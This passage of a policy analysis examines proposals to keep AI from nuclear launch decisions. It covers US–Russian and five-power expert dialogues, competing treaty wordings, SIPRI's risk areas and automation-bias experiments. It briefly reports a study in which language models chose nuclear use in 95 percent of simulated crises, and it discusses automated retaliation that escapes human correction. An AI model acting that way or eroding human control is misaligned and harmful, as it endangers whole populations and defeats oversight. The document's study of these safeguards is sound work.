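The most detailed US–Russian work was mainly about cyberattacks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, opened a Track II dialogue in Moscow in 2019 and continued it by video through 2021. Seven of the ten Russian participants came from institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences. They included Viktor Esin, a retired colonel general and former chief of staff of Russia's strategic missile forces. Dumbacher, who later worked on the Biden–Xi commitment, took part on the Western side.

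The results appeared in English and Russian as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), nineteen months after the invasion. Participation did not imply agreement with every recommendation. The six proposals ask both countries to:

- stay out of each other's nuclear systems;
- separate nuclear from conventional command systems where they can;
- improve cybersecurity;
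- communicate more when tension rises;
- require the same approval for a cyber operation that might disrupt the other's deterrent as for the use of a nuclear weapon;
- drop policies that threaten nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for severe attacks on nuclear command itself.

Machine learning comes up only in passing, as something an intruder might tamper with. Still, the approval rule would restrict AI quite effectively. If only a president could authorise such an operation, neither software nor a junior officer could begin one, whereas Sisson's proposal of September 2026 would exclude only software.

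The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group brings together former ministers, officials and officers. Its leaders for several years included Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister who headed the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. An early statement by the group deals with cyber threats to nuclear command and does not mention AI. The group came closest to the subject in *Advancing Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Region* (June 2021). The signatories, four of them Russian, warned that AI combined with faster weapons could remove humans from being "in" or "on" the decision-making loop, but none of the eight steps they proposed names AI.

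Ivanov was the only Russian to sign the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Advancing Global Nuclear “Fail-Safe”* (2023), which does not mention AI. The group's *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition* (2024) lists two Russians, an independent researcher and an employee of the European Leadership Network, but not Ivanov. It mentions AI as one of several technologies that could leave leaders less time to decide. The group's *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025) also describes AI only as something that makes existing dangers worse.

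In February 2026 the group joined four other bodies in a statement, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). The signatories warned more specifically than before about AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making. They recommended that each state strengthen its own safeguards, for example through fail-safe reviews, but proposed no limit on AI. A former commander of India's strategic forces, a former Pakistani army chief and two Chinese experts signed it. The only signatory listed under Russia was the independent researcher, who was now also listed under Greece. The group had become more global, but it no longer had a Russian member who could plausibly take a proposal to the Kremlin.

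Pugwash has addressed AI more directly. Herb Lin, a Stanford researcher and veteran of the US–Russian cyber dialogue, gave a plenary talk on it at the Pugwash conference in Hiroshima in November 2025. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) distinguished the risks of a country's own AI, on which he concentrated, from those of an adversary's AI, which might interfere with command systems, deceive leaders or threaten the survival of nuclear forces. According to Pugwash, twenty specialists met in Rome in July 2026 to continue the discussion. These are contributions by individuals from many countries, not a US–Russian position.

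### What worries Russian experts

Russian publications are a better guide to Russian concerns than the Normandy summaries, which do not attribute views by nationality. Oleg Shakirov, a former researcher at PIR Center, a Moscow arms control institute, surveyed these publications in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), written for the European Leadership Network. He found two expert communities that only occasionally overlap. Contributors to military journals cover technical matters such as early warning, while international relations scholars focus on diplomacy and strategic stability. A Western delegation that meets only the international relations scholars may therefore learn little about what Russian officers expect from AI.

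One concern in this literature is that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. Such an attack could happen without a nuclear weapon or any AI in the launch decision. The danger from conventional weapons became much less hypothetical in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones struck bomber bases deep inside Russia.

Missile defence is an older grievance. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange missile-launch data around the clock. Participants in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's dialogue say it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and liability and partly because Russia grew more concerned about American missile defence. An attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed. Perry World House notes that Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences,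 the "Golden Dome", in January 2025.

These concerns come together in a simple calculation of how much of a country's force could retaliate after a first strike:

Warheads that reach their targets = deployed warheads × share that survive × share that get through defences

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,500 deployed warheads, that 20 percent would survive an attack, and that 90 percent of those would get through the attacker's defences. It could retaliate with 270. If AI helps the attacker find mobile launchers, so that only 5 percent survive, and improves its defences, so that only 60 percent of those get through, the number falls to 45. Qi described the weaker side's fear of such a loss, and human control of launches would not remove that fear.

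The Normandy briefing treats this fear of detection as essentially a Chinese problem, because China relies on mobile land-based missiles while Russia and the Western powers depend much more on submarines. That seems mistaken about Russia, which also has a large force of road-mobile missiles.

The same calculation helps explain why Russian and Western experts can judge one weapon differently. The Euro-Atlantic group named hypersonic missiles among the weapons that dangerously shorten decision time. PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons* describes hypersonic weapons as also stabilising, because they can penetrate missile defences and so strengthen deterrence. But the division is not strictly national, since the chairman of PIR Center's executive board was one of the four Russians who signed the Euro-Atlantic group's 2021 statement.

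Russian experts also see military benefits in AI. Dmitry Stefanovich of IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, wrote that Russia was using AI, or planned to, for logistics, for missile warning and to make the control of nuclear weapons more resilient. Shakirov recommended that states look for stabilising uses of AI. A tool that kept communications working after an attack could reassure Moscow that it did not need to fire early, but Western experts might worry that the same tool was a step towards a more automatic Perimeter.

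*Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) considers AI together with hypersonic, space and cyber weapons, and argues that the collapse of arms control has made technology crucial to strategic stability. If Russian negotiators think the same way, they may want to discuss missile defence before they sign a separate pledge on AI. A pledge about human responsibility alone might be easier to agree on. Vadim Kozyulin, who took part in the American cyber dialogue and now works at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru that Russia consistently emphasises the human role in military AI (*Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере*, 2026). His remarks concern military AI in general and are not a commitment about nuclear launch.

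Western experts share some of these worries. The VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* reports on a talk by the French researcher Héloïse Fayet, in which the main concerns were AI's effect on launch on warning and its ability to improve detection. She supported a P5 initiative on the subject. Western and Russian experts differ mainly in emphasis. The Normandy recommendations repeatedly stress human control, while the Russian writers give more weight to whether their forces could survive and retaliate.

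### Two countries or five

Talks between two countries have produced more detailed results. Americans and Russians worked out who should approve a dangerous cyber operation and what a shared launch-data centre might do, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared definitions term by term. Two countries can also choose a narrow subject, as when the Geneva Centre for Security Policy held a US–China meeting on AI and nuclear energy in Vienna in December 2025. The chair's summary, *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026), notes that cooperation was most likely on technical matters and preventing incidents.

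The Normandy meetings, which involved five countries, produced a simple principle and long lists of measures, few of which specify who would do what. The organisers consulted ambassadors and aimed their work at an existing official forum, which was slow to respond. The February 2025 briefing said that the official P5 dialogue did not cover AI and nuclear weapons. According to the Vienna summary, no meeting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had discussed AI and nuclear matters in substance by the end of 2025. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed outcome document.

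Some of the vagueness may come from the way the convenors reported the meetings. Negotiators can learn more from a disagreement when they know which country's experts hold each view. *Nuclear Risks* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives the British, Russian, French, Chinese and American experts a section each before looking for common ground. The European Leadership Network commissioned separate surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking before it published *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024).

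A short declaration by all five countries still makes sense, especially because Britain and France have already joined the United States in a similar one. Rules on missile defence or access to warning data would probably have to begin between Washington and Moscow. Governments may prefer another combination of countries. On 11 November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* cited a South China Morning Post report that those three countries were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, ahead of a planned summit in Shenzhen. The reported talks did not include France or Britain.

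## Wording a ban on AI launch authority

Experts in both the US–China and the five-power talks accepted that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Turning this principle into a rule is harder, because there are several steps between a missile warning and a launch, and a machine could take over any of them. Drafters must choose which steps to reserve for people, which governments to bind and what form the promise should take.

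### Informing, deciding, authorising and executing

In an American retaliation, the president receives information and advice from satellites, officers and advisers, decides on a response and authorises it with his codes, and missile crews execute the order. A ban that covered only machine decisions would still allow software to provide most of that information and advice, and perhaps to transmit the order and fire the missiles. But a ban on machine execution would have to exempt guidance in flight, since every ballistic missile guides itself once it has been fired.

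Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested three short declarations that each nuclear-armed state could make:

- humans will always authorise the use of nuclear weapons;
- the state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear weapons;
- AI that supports nuclear decisions will always offer non-nuclear responses as well as nuclear ones.

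The Nuclear Threat Initiative published the paper in August 2021. Jill Hruby had run Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and had just become the Energy Department's under secretary for nuclear security.

The promise about authorisation is the closest to a launch ban. It would stop a machine from ordering an attack on its own, but it does not specify when the human must act. A leader who approved a launch in advance, on conditions that a computer would later check, could claim to have authorised it.

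The promise about autonomous weapons concerns what happens after launch. Hruby and Miller call a nuclear weapon fully autonomous if it can, for example, change course, avoid interceptors, identify a target, loiter or return home without human help. Ballistic missiles don't qualify, because people choose their targets and course beforehand. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is harder to classify because Moscow has not disclosed how much it can do without human help. Hruby and Miller think it is probably only semi-autonomous, partly because such a large warhead makes finding a precise target largely unnecessary.

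Hruby and Miller would ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons until engineers understand the technology better and have proved it, though an agreement could allow some partial autonomy. The specialists Jessica Cox and Heather Williams had proposed banning or limiting only autonomous weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Hruby and Miller thought a ban on all full autonomy would be more prudent for now and probably easier to verify. Their view on verification seems optimistic, given Kahl's warning that inspectors cannot see from the outside whether a platform carries AI.

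The promise about decision support sets a requirement for software rather than a ban. A state could easily technically comply with a program that lists one non-nuclear response at the bottom, with a low estimate of its chances of success.

Hruby and Miller would allow some uses of AI in nuclear forces. They rated keeping communications working as the least risky use in NC3 and automated retaliation as the riskiest. They also asked for openly published research on testing and fail-safe design, and suggested that the P5 put emerging technology on their annual agenda.

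### Declarations, laws, pledges and treaties

A government can issue a national declaration without waiting for a rival, and can withdraw it just as easily. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint declaration of this kind in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They presented human control as "long-standing policy", so the declaration required no change from any of them.

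Each side can hold the other to a joint pledge, but the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi is a loose example because each government published its own account. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two texts side by side. Their wording on human control is almost identical, except that the presidents "affirmed" the need for it in the American version and "stressed" it in the Chinese one. Only the American version includes a call for prudence in developing military AI. In both versions, the sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI.

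Domestic law is another route, and harder for a new president to reverse. Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions (cited in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), a brief for the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress for a much wider statute requiring meaningful human control over any use of potentially lethal force, conventional or nuclear. A Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", but Chaudhry and Klein worried that this could allow very little judgement in some operations and that new Pentagon leaders could change it.

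They included conventional weapons because of a danger they call "artificial escalation". If two rivals both rely on AI, each side's system may react to moves the other's prompted. Commanders who expect the enemy to act at machine speed may defer to their own software to keep up. A conventional clash could then grow into a nuclear one even though nobody had given a machine launch authority.

The statute was one of six recommendations to Washington. For nuclear command itself, Chaudhry and Klein would "prohibit or place extremely stringent constraints" on AI in the riskiest decisions, use safer alternatives where they exist, and require human control at each step by people who understand the system's criteria. The other four cover:

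- a formal promise never to strike first, and better hotlines;
- American leadership on international standards;
- audits and stress tests before the armed forces buy AI;
- research on managing the risks of AI in NC3.

A drafter could not use the nuclear recommendation as it stands, because Chaudhry and Klein do not specify which uses would be prohibited and which would be strictly constrained.

A treaty would legally bind its members, but they would have to define their terms and probably agree on how to check compliance. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, the report of a one-day consultation on 13 July 2026, expresses doubt that a single treaty would be enough, because AI has many uses and private companies develop much of it. The report instead envisages layers of rules for particular actors and applications, including legal prohibitions, political commitments, export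 controls and industry codes. These rules would govern how armed forces apply AI without restricting most AI development.

The report reflects a range of views, and the twenty specialists did not have to endorse it. But it firmly recommends that governments agree on core norms without waiting for a solution to verification, including the norm that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That seems right for this kind of norm. Nobody can inspect a rival's launch software, but a government that has publicly promised not to let AI launch nuclear weapons would at least find it more awkward to fund a system that does, and its officers could cite that promise to oppose it.

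### Calls for a wider prohibition

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) wants a much stricter rule. Its *Nuclear Weapons and AI* calls for all nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and for humans to keep control over nuclear use. An IPPNW working group formed in Nagasaki in October 2025 coordinates the campaign. IPPNW has also argued for a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapon systems, whereas Hruby and Miller's ban on autonomous weapons would last only until the technology was proven. IPPNW sees keeping AI out as an interim step towards abolishing nuclear weapons.

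Under a complete exclusion of AI, governments would not have to decide which uses are safe, or be tempted to introduce decision software gradually, through tools that look harmless. But the exclusion would forbid AI that defends nuclear communications against hackers, one of the uses that Hruby and Miller considered most beneficial. It would also cover existing warning software if "AI" included rule-based programs.

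The day after the Pugwash consultation, a larger meeting opened at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) lists nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the participants. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reports that more than 200 participants, including 30 Nobel laureates and prize-winning organisations, affirmed the final text, the Rome Declaration. A similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier had asked only for more dialogue on AI.

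The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to preserve meaningful human control. Elsewhere it recommends that nuclear-armed states conduct fail-safe reviews, lengthen decision times and move away from launch on warning.

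The treaty call is milder than IPPNW's own demand, although IPPNW was a partner in the meeting. The word "reckless" probably made it easier for such a mixed group to agree, but it would give negotiators a great deal of trouble because every government considers its own programmes careful. The meaning of "meaningful human control" is no more settled, and Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* describes its definition as a recurrent theme of the discussions. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point but said its practical value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

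Drafters could also define the prohibition by its effect. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the Asilomar Process, would require AI to reinforce barriers against nuclear use and never erode them. A secretariat adopted the principles after deliberations among more than 100 experts. Defining the ban by effect avoids arguments about what counts as launching or informing, but one tool can both reinforce and erode the barriers. Warning software might catch more false alarms than officers do, and also make officers less willing to question the alarms it passes.

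### Five systems under four wordings

Differences between these texts are easier to see when applied to particular machines. The comparison below treats four of them as if they were binding rules, which none of them is:

- **United States and China, 2024.** The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) affirms "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".
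- **United States, Britain and France, 2022.** The three will maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.
- **Nobel laureates, 2026.** No automated system should make the final launch decision, and a treaty should prohibit reckless integration.
- **IPPNW.** The nine states "must not integrate AI into nuclear weapons command and control systems", and humans must keep control over use.

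All five imagined systems use machine learning, so that nobody can deny that they are AI.

| Imagined system | US–China | US–UK–French | Laureates | IPPNW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that detects an attack and fires nuclear missiles with no human taking part | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| A retaliation system that a leader switches on in a crisis, and that fires by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the leadership | Unclear | Forbids | Unclear | Forbids |
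| Software that ranks strike options for a president, who then chooses | Permits | Unclear | Unclear | Forbids |
| Software that declares a missile warning confirmed without an officer's agreement | Permits | Forbids | Unclear | Unclear |
| Drones with conventional explosives that use AI to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear missile launchers | Permits | Permits | Unclear | Permits |

A government's lawyers could dispute several of these readings, especially for the retaliation system. Under the US–China text, the system's owner could say that a human controlled the decision by setting the conditions and turning the system on. A critic would reply that the machine decided whether the conditions were met, when nobody could correct it. Hruby and Miller cite the risk researcher Anthony Barrett's suggestion that Perimeter might mistake a meteorite strike for American warheads. The laureates'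 phrase "final decision" is open to the same dispute. The three Western governments' wording handles the case better because it covers both informing and executing a decision, and the system detects the explosions and fires the missiles without human involvement.

The result would change if the same system ran on fixed rules, as Perimeter did. IPPNW's ban on AI might not cover it, although the organisation also condemns automation, and it would still be arguable whether the system met IPPNW's demand for human control over use. The laureates' sentence on launch uses the term "automated system", which covers both old and new software. The two government texts do not mention AI, so they do not depend on how it is defined.

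A drafter could close the gap by requiring a living person to order each launch after the event that prompts it. But this requirement might forbid a plan proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, and described by Hruby and Miller. Under the plan, a president would decide, while missiles were in flight, what should happen if he died. The forces would act only after several confirmed nuclear explosions and a delay of some hours. The plan is meant to relieve a president of the pressure to fire at once. An exception for advance orders that people carry out, and can refuse, would preserve it.

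The US–China text permits software that ranks options, because a human clearly makes the choice. The Western text requires human involvement in informing the decision but does not specify how much. The three governments comply if officers check the ranking and can explain it, but their compliance is doubtful if the president sees three options that nobody else has reviewed. Whether the laureates' text permits such software depends on what counts as reckless.

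The missile-warning software shows why the verb "informing" matters. Under the US–China text, a president could decide to retaliate based entirely on a computer's warning, and the decision would still be his. The Western text would require at least that an officer help confirm the attack. This is a constraint because not every commander has wanted a person at that step. Hruby and Miller report that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued before Congress in 2020 that humans should be on the loop in missile detection rather than in the loop, to gain speed.

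It is unclear whether IPPNW's text covers early-warning systems. Some specialists count early warning as part of command and control, as the Pentagon does, and others treat it separately, so a drafter who wants to cover warning systems should name them.

The drones fall outside almost all of the proposals because they are not nuclear weapons and play no part in their owner's nuclear command. The laureates come closest to covering them by opposing the malicious use of AI in "cyber operations and attacks against critical nuclear infrastructure". That might include a physical attack, although the context suggests hacking. The statute that Chaudhry and Klein wanted would require human control over the drones, but a human could still send them. The Pugwash report lists AI that helps one state destroy another's nuclear forces among the uses of particular concern, as Chinese and Russian experts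 would. A launch ban is the wrong way to address this danger, and governments would need a separate rule about targets.

The newest US–China wording is broader, at least as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 20 November 2026. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover the drones, but "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who pressed a button to release a swarm would be involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

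There may now be a forum for a pledge that includes Russia. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The three leaders set no date for the dialogue and made no arms-control commitments.

### Whether the ban is empty

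Some critics think drafting a ban is a waste of effort because no leader would hand a launch decision to a machine. The AI Frontiers commentary, published in June 2026, makes this argument most bluntly, objecting to the alarm over a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. On this view, such results are weak evidence of real danger if nobody will ever give a model that choice.

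The commentary argues that leaders trust their own judgement and would not surrender the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear war, it says. AI helps them find moving targets over weeks of fighting, but most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals by China's armed forces, none of which involved nuclear decisions. It concludes that Biden and Xi could agree so easily because they were renouncing something they would never have considered. It recommends that governments drop "purely symbolic measures" and regulate weapons that leave leaders less time, above all hypersonic missiles.

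This persuasively explains why leaders keep control while they are alive and in contact with their forces. But confidence in their own judgement doesn't help leaders who expect to be killed, and that fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Hruby and Miller add two other motives for automated retaliation. A state with a small or exposed arsenal may fear losing it before an order gets through, and some strategists believe that war has become too fast for people. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught in American military education, proposed an AI-based system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" faster than an attack could overwhelm them. American decision-makers have rejected automatic retaliation, but it evidently appeals to some experts.

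Perimeter also gives the critics some support, since it apparently kept a human crew at the last step. The record suggests that leaders may arrange in advance for retaliation after their deaths, but have preferred to entrust it to people. A ban on machines that fire without any human involvement would probably change nothing today, but one that clearly covered conditional retaliation would rule out something a nuclear power has come close to building.

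Defenders of the 2024 pledge make a more modest claim. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Novelty does not make a promise effective. But in June 2024, participants in the Geneva talks noted that the five powers had failed to agree on even a broad declaration of human responsibility, which suggests that such promises require states to give something up. Some of the five may have wanted concessions elsewhere first, or preferred to keep their options open.

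Other advocates accept much of the criticism but conclude that the restriction should be wider. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told the laureates' assembly that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of both nuclear plans and key decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the text of his remarks, quotes the commander of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast amounts of data. The commander was describing the use of AI to inform people, which the US–China sentence permits, and not launch decisions, so his statement does not directly contradict the AI Frontiers commentary.

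The commentary is less convincing when it claims that leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, because software that selects the evidence they see helps to form that judgement. Elsewhere, it warns that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including some whose countries have nuclear weapons.

A limit on hypersonic missiles is not obviously easier to achieve than a ban on AI launch authority. These missiles may cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes, which is a good reason to limit them. But Russia values them as a way through American missile defences and would expect something substantial in return. It would give up much less by agreeing to a ban on AI launch authority. The Rome Declaration calls for both this ban and longer decision times, and governments could start with whichever they can agree on.

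## Defining human control so that it can be judged

Most of the texts compared above promise human control, but none describes how to check that people have it. The usual answer is to keep a human in the loop. Specialists generally consider this necessary, because otherwise a machine could start a nuclear war alone, but insufficient, because the person's approval may be only a formality, as Sun Chenghao complained. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (October 2025), by Fei Su, Wilfred Wan and two colleagues, discusses the problem at length. It cites experts who call human-control pledges "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules come with them.

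### A warning on its way to the president

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are three days into a naval clash. Only the president can order a launch, and people use or approve the software's output at every stage.

1. An image-recognition program chooses which 200 of 40,000 satellite photographs the analysts will examine. Its designers trained it to find missile launchers on the move, so the analysts see many of those and hardly any quiet bases. They no longer control what counts as evidence.
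2. A language model condenses the analysts' reports into one page. One analyst wrote that the launchers might be dispersing for their own protection, and the page leaves that out. The senior officers don't know that a model wrote it, so they have no particular reason to ask for the original.
3. Warning software reports a probable launch with 94 percent confidence. The duty officer cannot see how it arrived at that figure. It has been right in every exercise for four years, and she confirms the alarm.
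4. A planning program ranks the possible responses and displays the best three. Waiting for more evidence came fourth.
5. The president has six minutes. His advisers agree with one another, which reassures him, but they have all read the same page. He chooses the first option.

This would probably comply with the US–China wording, because the president made the decision.

Shanahan argues that in chains like this one, a small error in one model can spread through connected systems and grow, especially when people under stress trust the machine too much. The error may begin far from nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed into nuclear command or could do so. The output of a language model used on an ordinary intelligence problem might later turn up in nuclear planning without a label. Shanahan is also wary of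 AI agents, programs that can act by themselves, because it is harder to enforce what an agent must never do than to give it a task.

Human staff have always filtered what presidents see, and Shanahan accepts that some of AI's effects may differ little from earlier practice. But a president can ask staff officers what they left out, and they will seldom all leave out the same thing, while many offices that use the same AI model might.

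Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options. He also wants them to commission studies now of how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, because there may be no time to ask in a crisis. Disclosure alone may not help much if AI contributed to most of a briefing. A president with six minutes to decide would also need to know which conclusions depend on the software and whether anyone reached them without it.

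### SIPRI's three areas of risk

SIPRI's researchers drew on official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing, mainly from nuclear-armed states, and sorted the dangers into three areas.

The first is nuclear command, where AI may contribute to warning, targeting and decision support. Software can report a false attack or miss a real one. The researchers point out that fear of missing a fast, stealthy attack may push states to automate further, which would give people less opportunity to catch a false alarm. They also think the shortage of data on past nuclear crises encourages reliance on language models, whose advice under pressure many experts distrust.

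The second area is the nuclear balance, where Chinese and Russian experts stress the danger that a rival's AI might find a country's nuclear forces. Some Americans share this worry, and a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued for road-mobile missiles because AI and better sensors might expose US submarines. A state that responds to this danger by adopting launch on warning could lose much of its human control without installing any AI of its own.

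The third area is non-nuclear weapons that use AI, including anti-satellite weapons, cyber operations and drones. Ukraine's AI-guided drones have damaged Russian bombers and early-warning radars. These weapons give states without a nuclear arsenal a way to affect the nuclear balance. They also affect human control, because an officer whose radar has been disabled loses the second source that might have exposed a false alarm.

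### What states mean by control

Governments have not fully explained which actions the American, British and French pledge of 2022 covers, so SIPRI looks at how states describe their own procedures. In the United States, Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the defense secretary approves the plans. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 implies several judgements, such as whether a conventional attack poses a critical threat to the state. Much of this work happens in peacetime. If software drew up the target lists years before a crisis, a president might choose freely among plans that nobody had properly reviewed.

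Governments have discussed human control in more detail in the UN talks on autonomous weapons than in any nuclear forum. SIPRI's researchers found that governments' positions in those talks differ considerably, and that several governments apply a different standard to nuclear weapons.

| State | Weapons in general | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; machines should help carry out what commanders intend | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision (2022 policy) |
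| Russia | Rejects the word "meaningful" and any debate about degrees of human involvement | No clear official position on AI; the head of its missile forces called replacing a human "currently impractical" |
| United Kingdom | Involvement varies with the weapon, the setting and the use | Joint pledge of 2022 |
| France | A human chain of command, with clear responsibility | Joint pledge of 2022 |
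| Pakistan | Restrictions on operation, with a national mechanism for oversight and investigation | Endorsed a 2024 international document that calls for human control |

The Russian commander qualified his objection with "currently." He objected that specialists had not yet fully studied the technology, so the objection could expire once they have. The American distinction is hard to apply to software that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, which could fall under both standards.

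Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle altogether. Their officials worry that praising human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States left a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons use out of its 2023 political declaration on military AI when it sought wider support.

The most usable definition comes from a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, which SIPRI summarises. Under this definition, operators must have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to obey the law. They must also be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets, area, duration and scale of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or switch off the system. The last requirement is hard to apply to nuclear missiles because nobody can recall one after launch. People must therefore be able to interrupt the process earlier, while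 they are still assessing the warning.

### SIPRI's proposals

SIPRI recommends that states, and above all the nuclear-armed ones:

- identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, perhaps through a UN study that collects governments' views;
- extend the declaration on human control to all nuclear-armed states and to allies whom they might consult;
- set stricter national standards for AI in nuclear systems, graded by risk as in the European Union's AI Act for civilian uses;
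- consider a shutdown mechanism for AI in the nuclear domain;
- ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems, possibly including any platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms;
- agree on rules of conduct for provocative activities, such as using AI to track submarines, modelled on the US–Soviet agreement of 1972 on incidents at sea;
- publish national policies on AI in nuclear forces and set up hotlines for AI incidents.

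The researchers consider a new forum unrealistic and would begin in existing ones, such as the international summits on responsible military AI. They favour the ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an early goal, partly because no such system is thought to be in service. The ban is easier to agree on for that reason, but it would not have changed anything in the imagined crisis, where people fired every weapon.

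The shutdown mechanism needs more thought than SIPRI gives it. A switch that disables faulty warning software might prevent a mistaken launch, but it might also leave a country unable to detect a real attack, and an enemy would have a strong motive to trigger it. This is the old tension between ensuring that nuclear weapons "always" work when ordered and ensuring that they are "never" used by mistake. A drafter would have to specify what people use instead when the software is off.

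### How people respond to a machine's advice

People can trust a machine too much or too little. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people, partly because the system misidentified the aircraft and its operators habitually relied on the automated settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. Psychologists call such unjustified distrust algorithm aversion.

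*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten more in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, a human analyst or an algorithm then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer. The experiment described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

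People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. A change isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. But the pattern suggests that knowing a little about AI can make people more compliant than knowing nothing, and many political leaders probably know a little.

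Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where respondents could check the picture themselves, civilians switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 9.0 percent of the time and cadets did so 3.9 percent of the time. The researchers estimated rates of 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets when they counted only rounds in which the algorithm was wrong and adjusted for skill and other differences.

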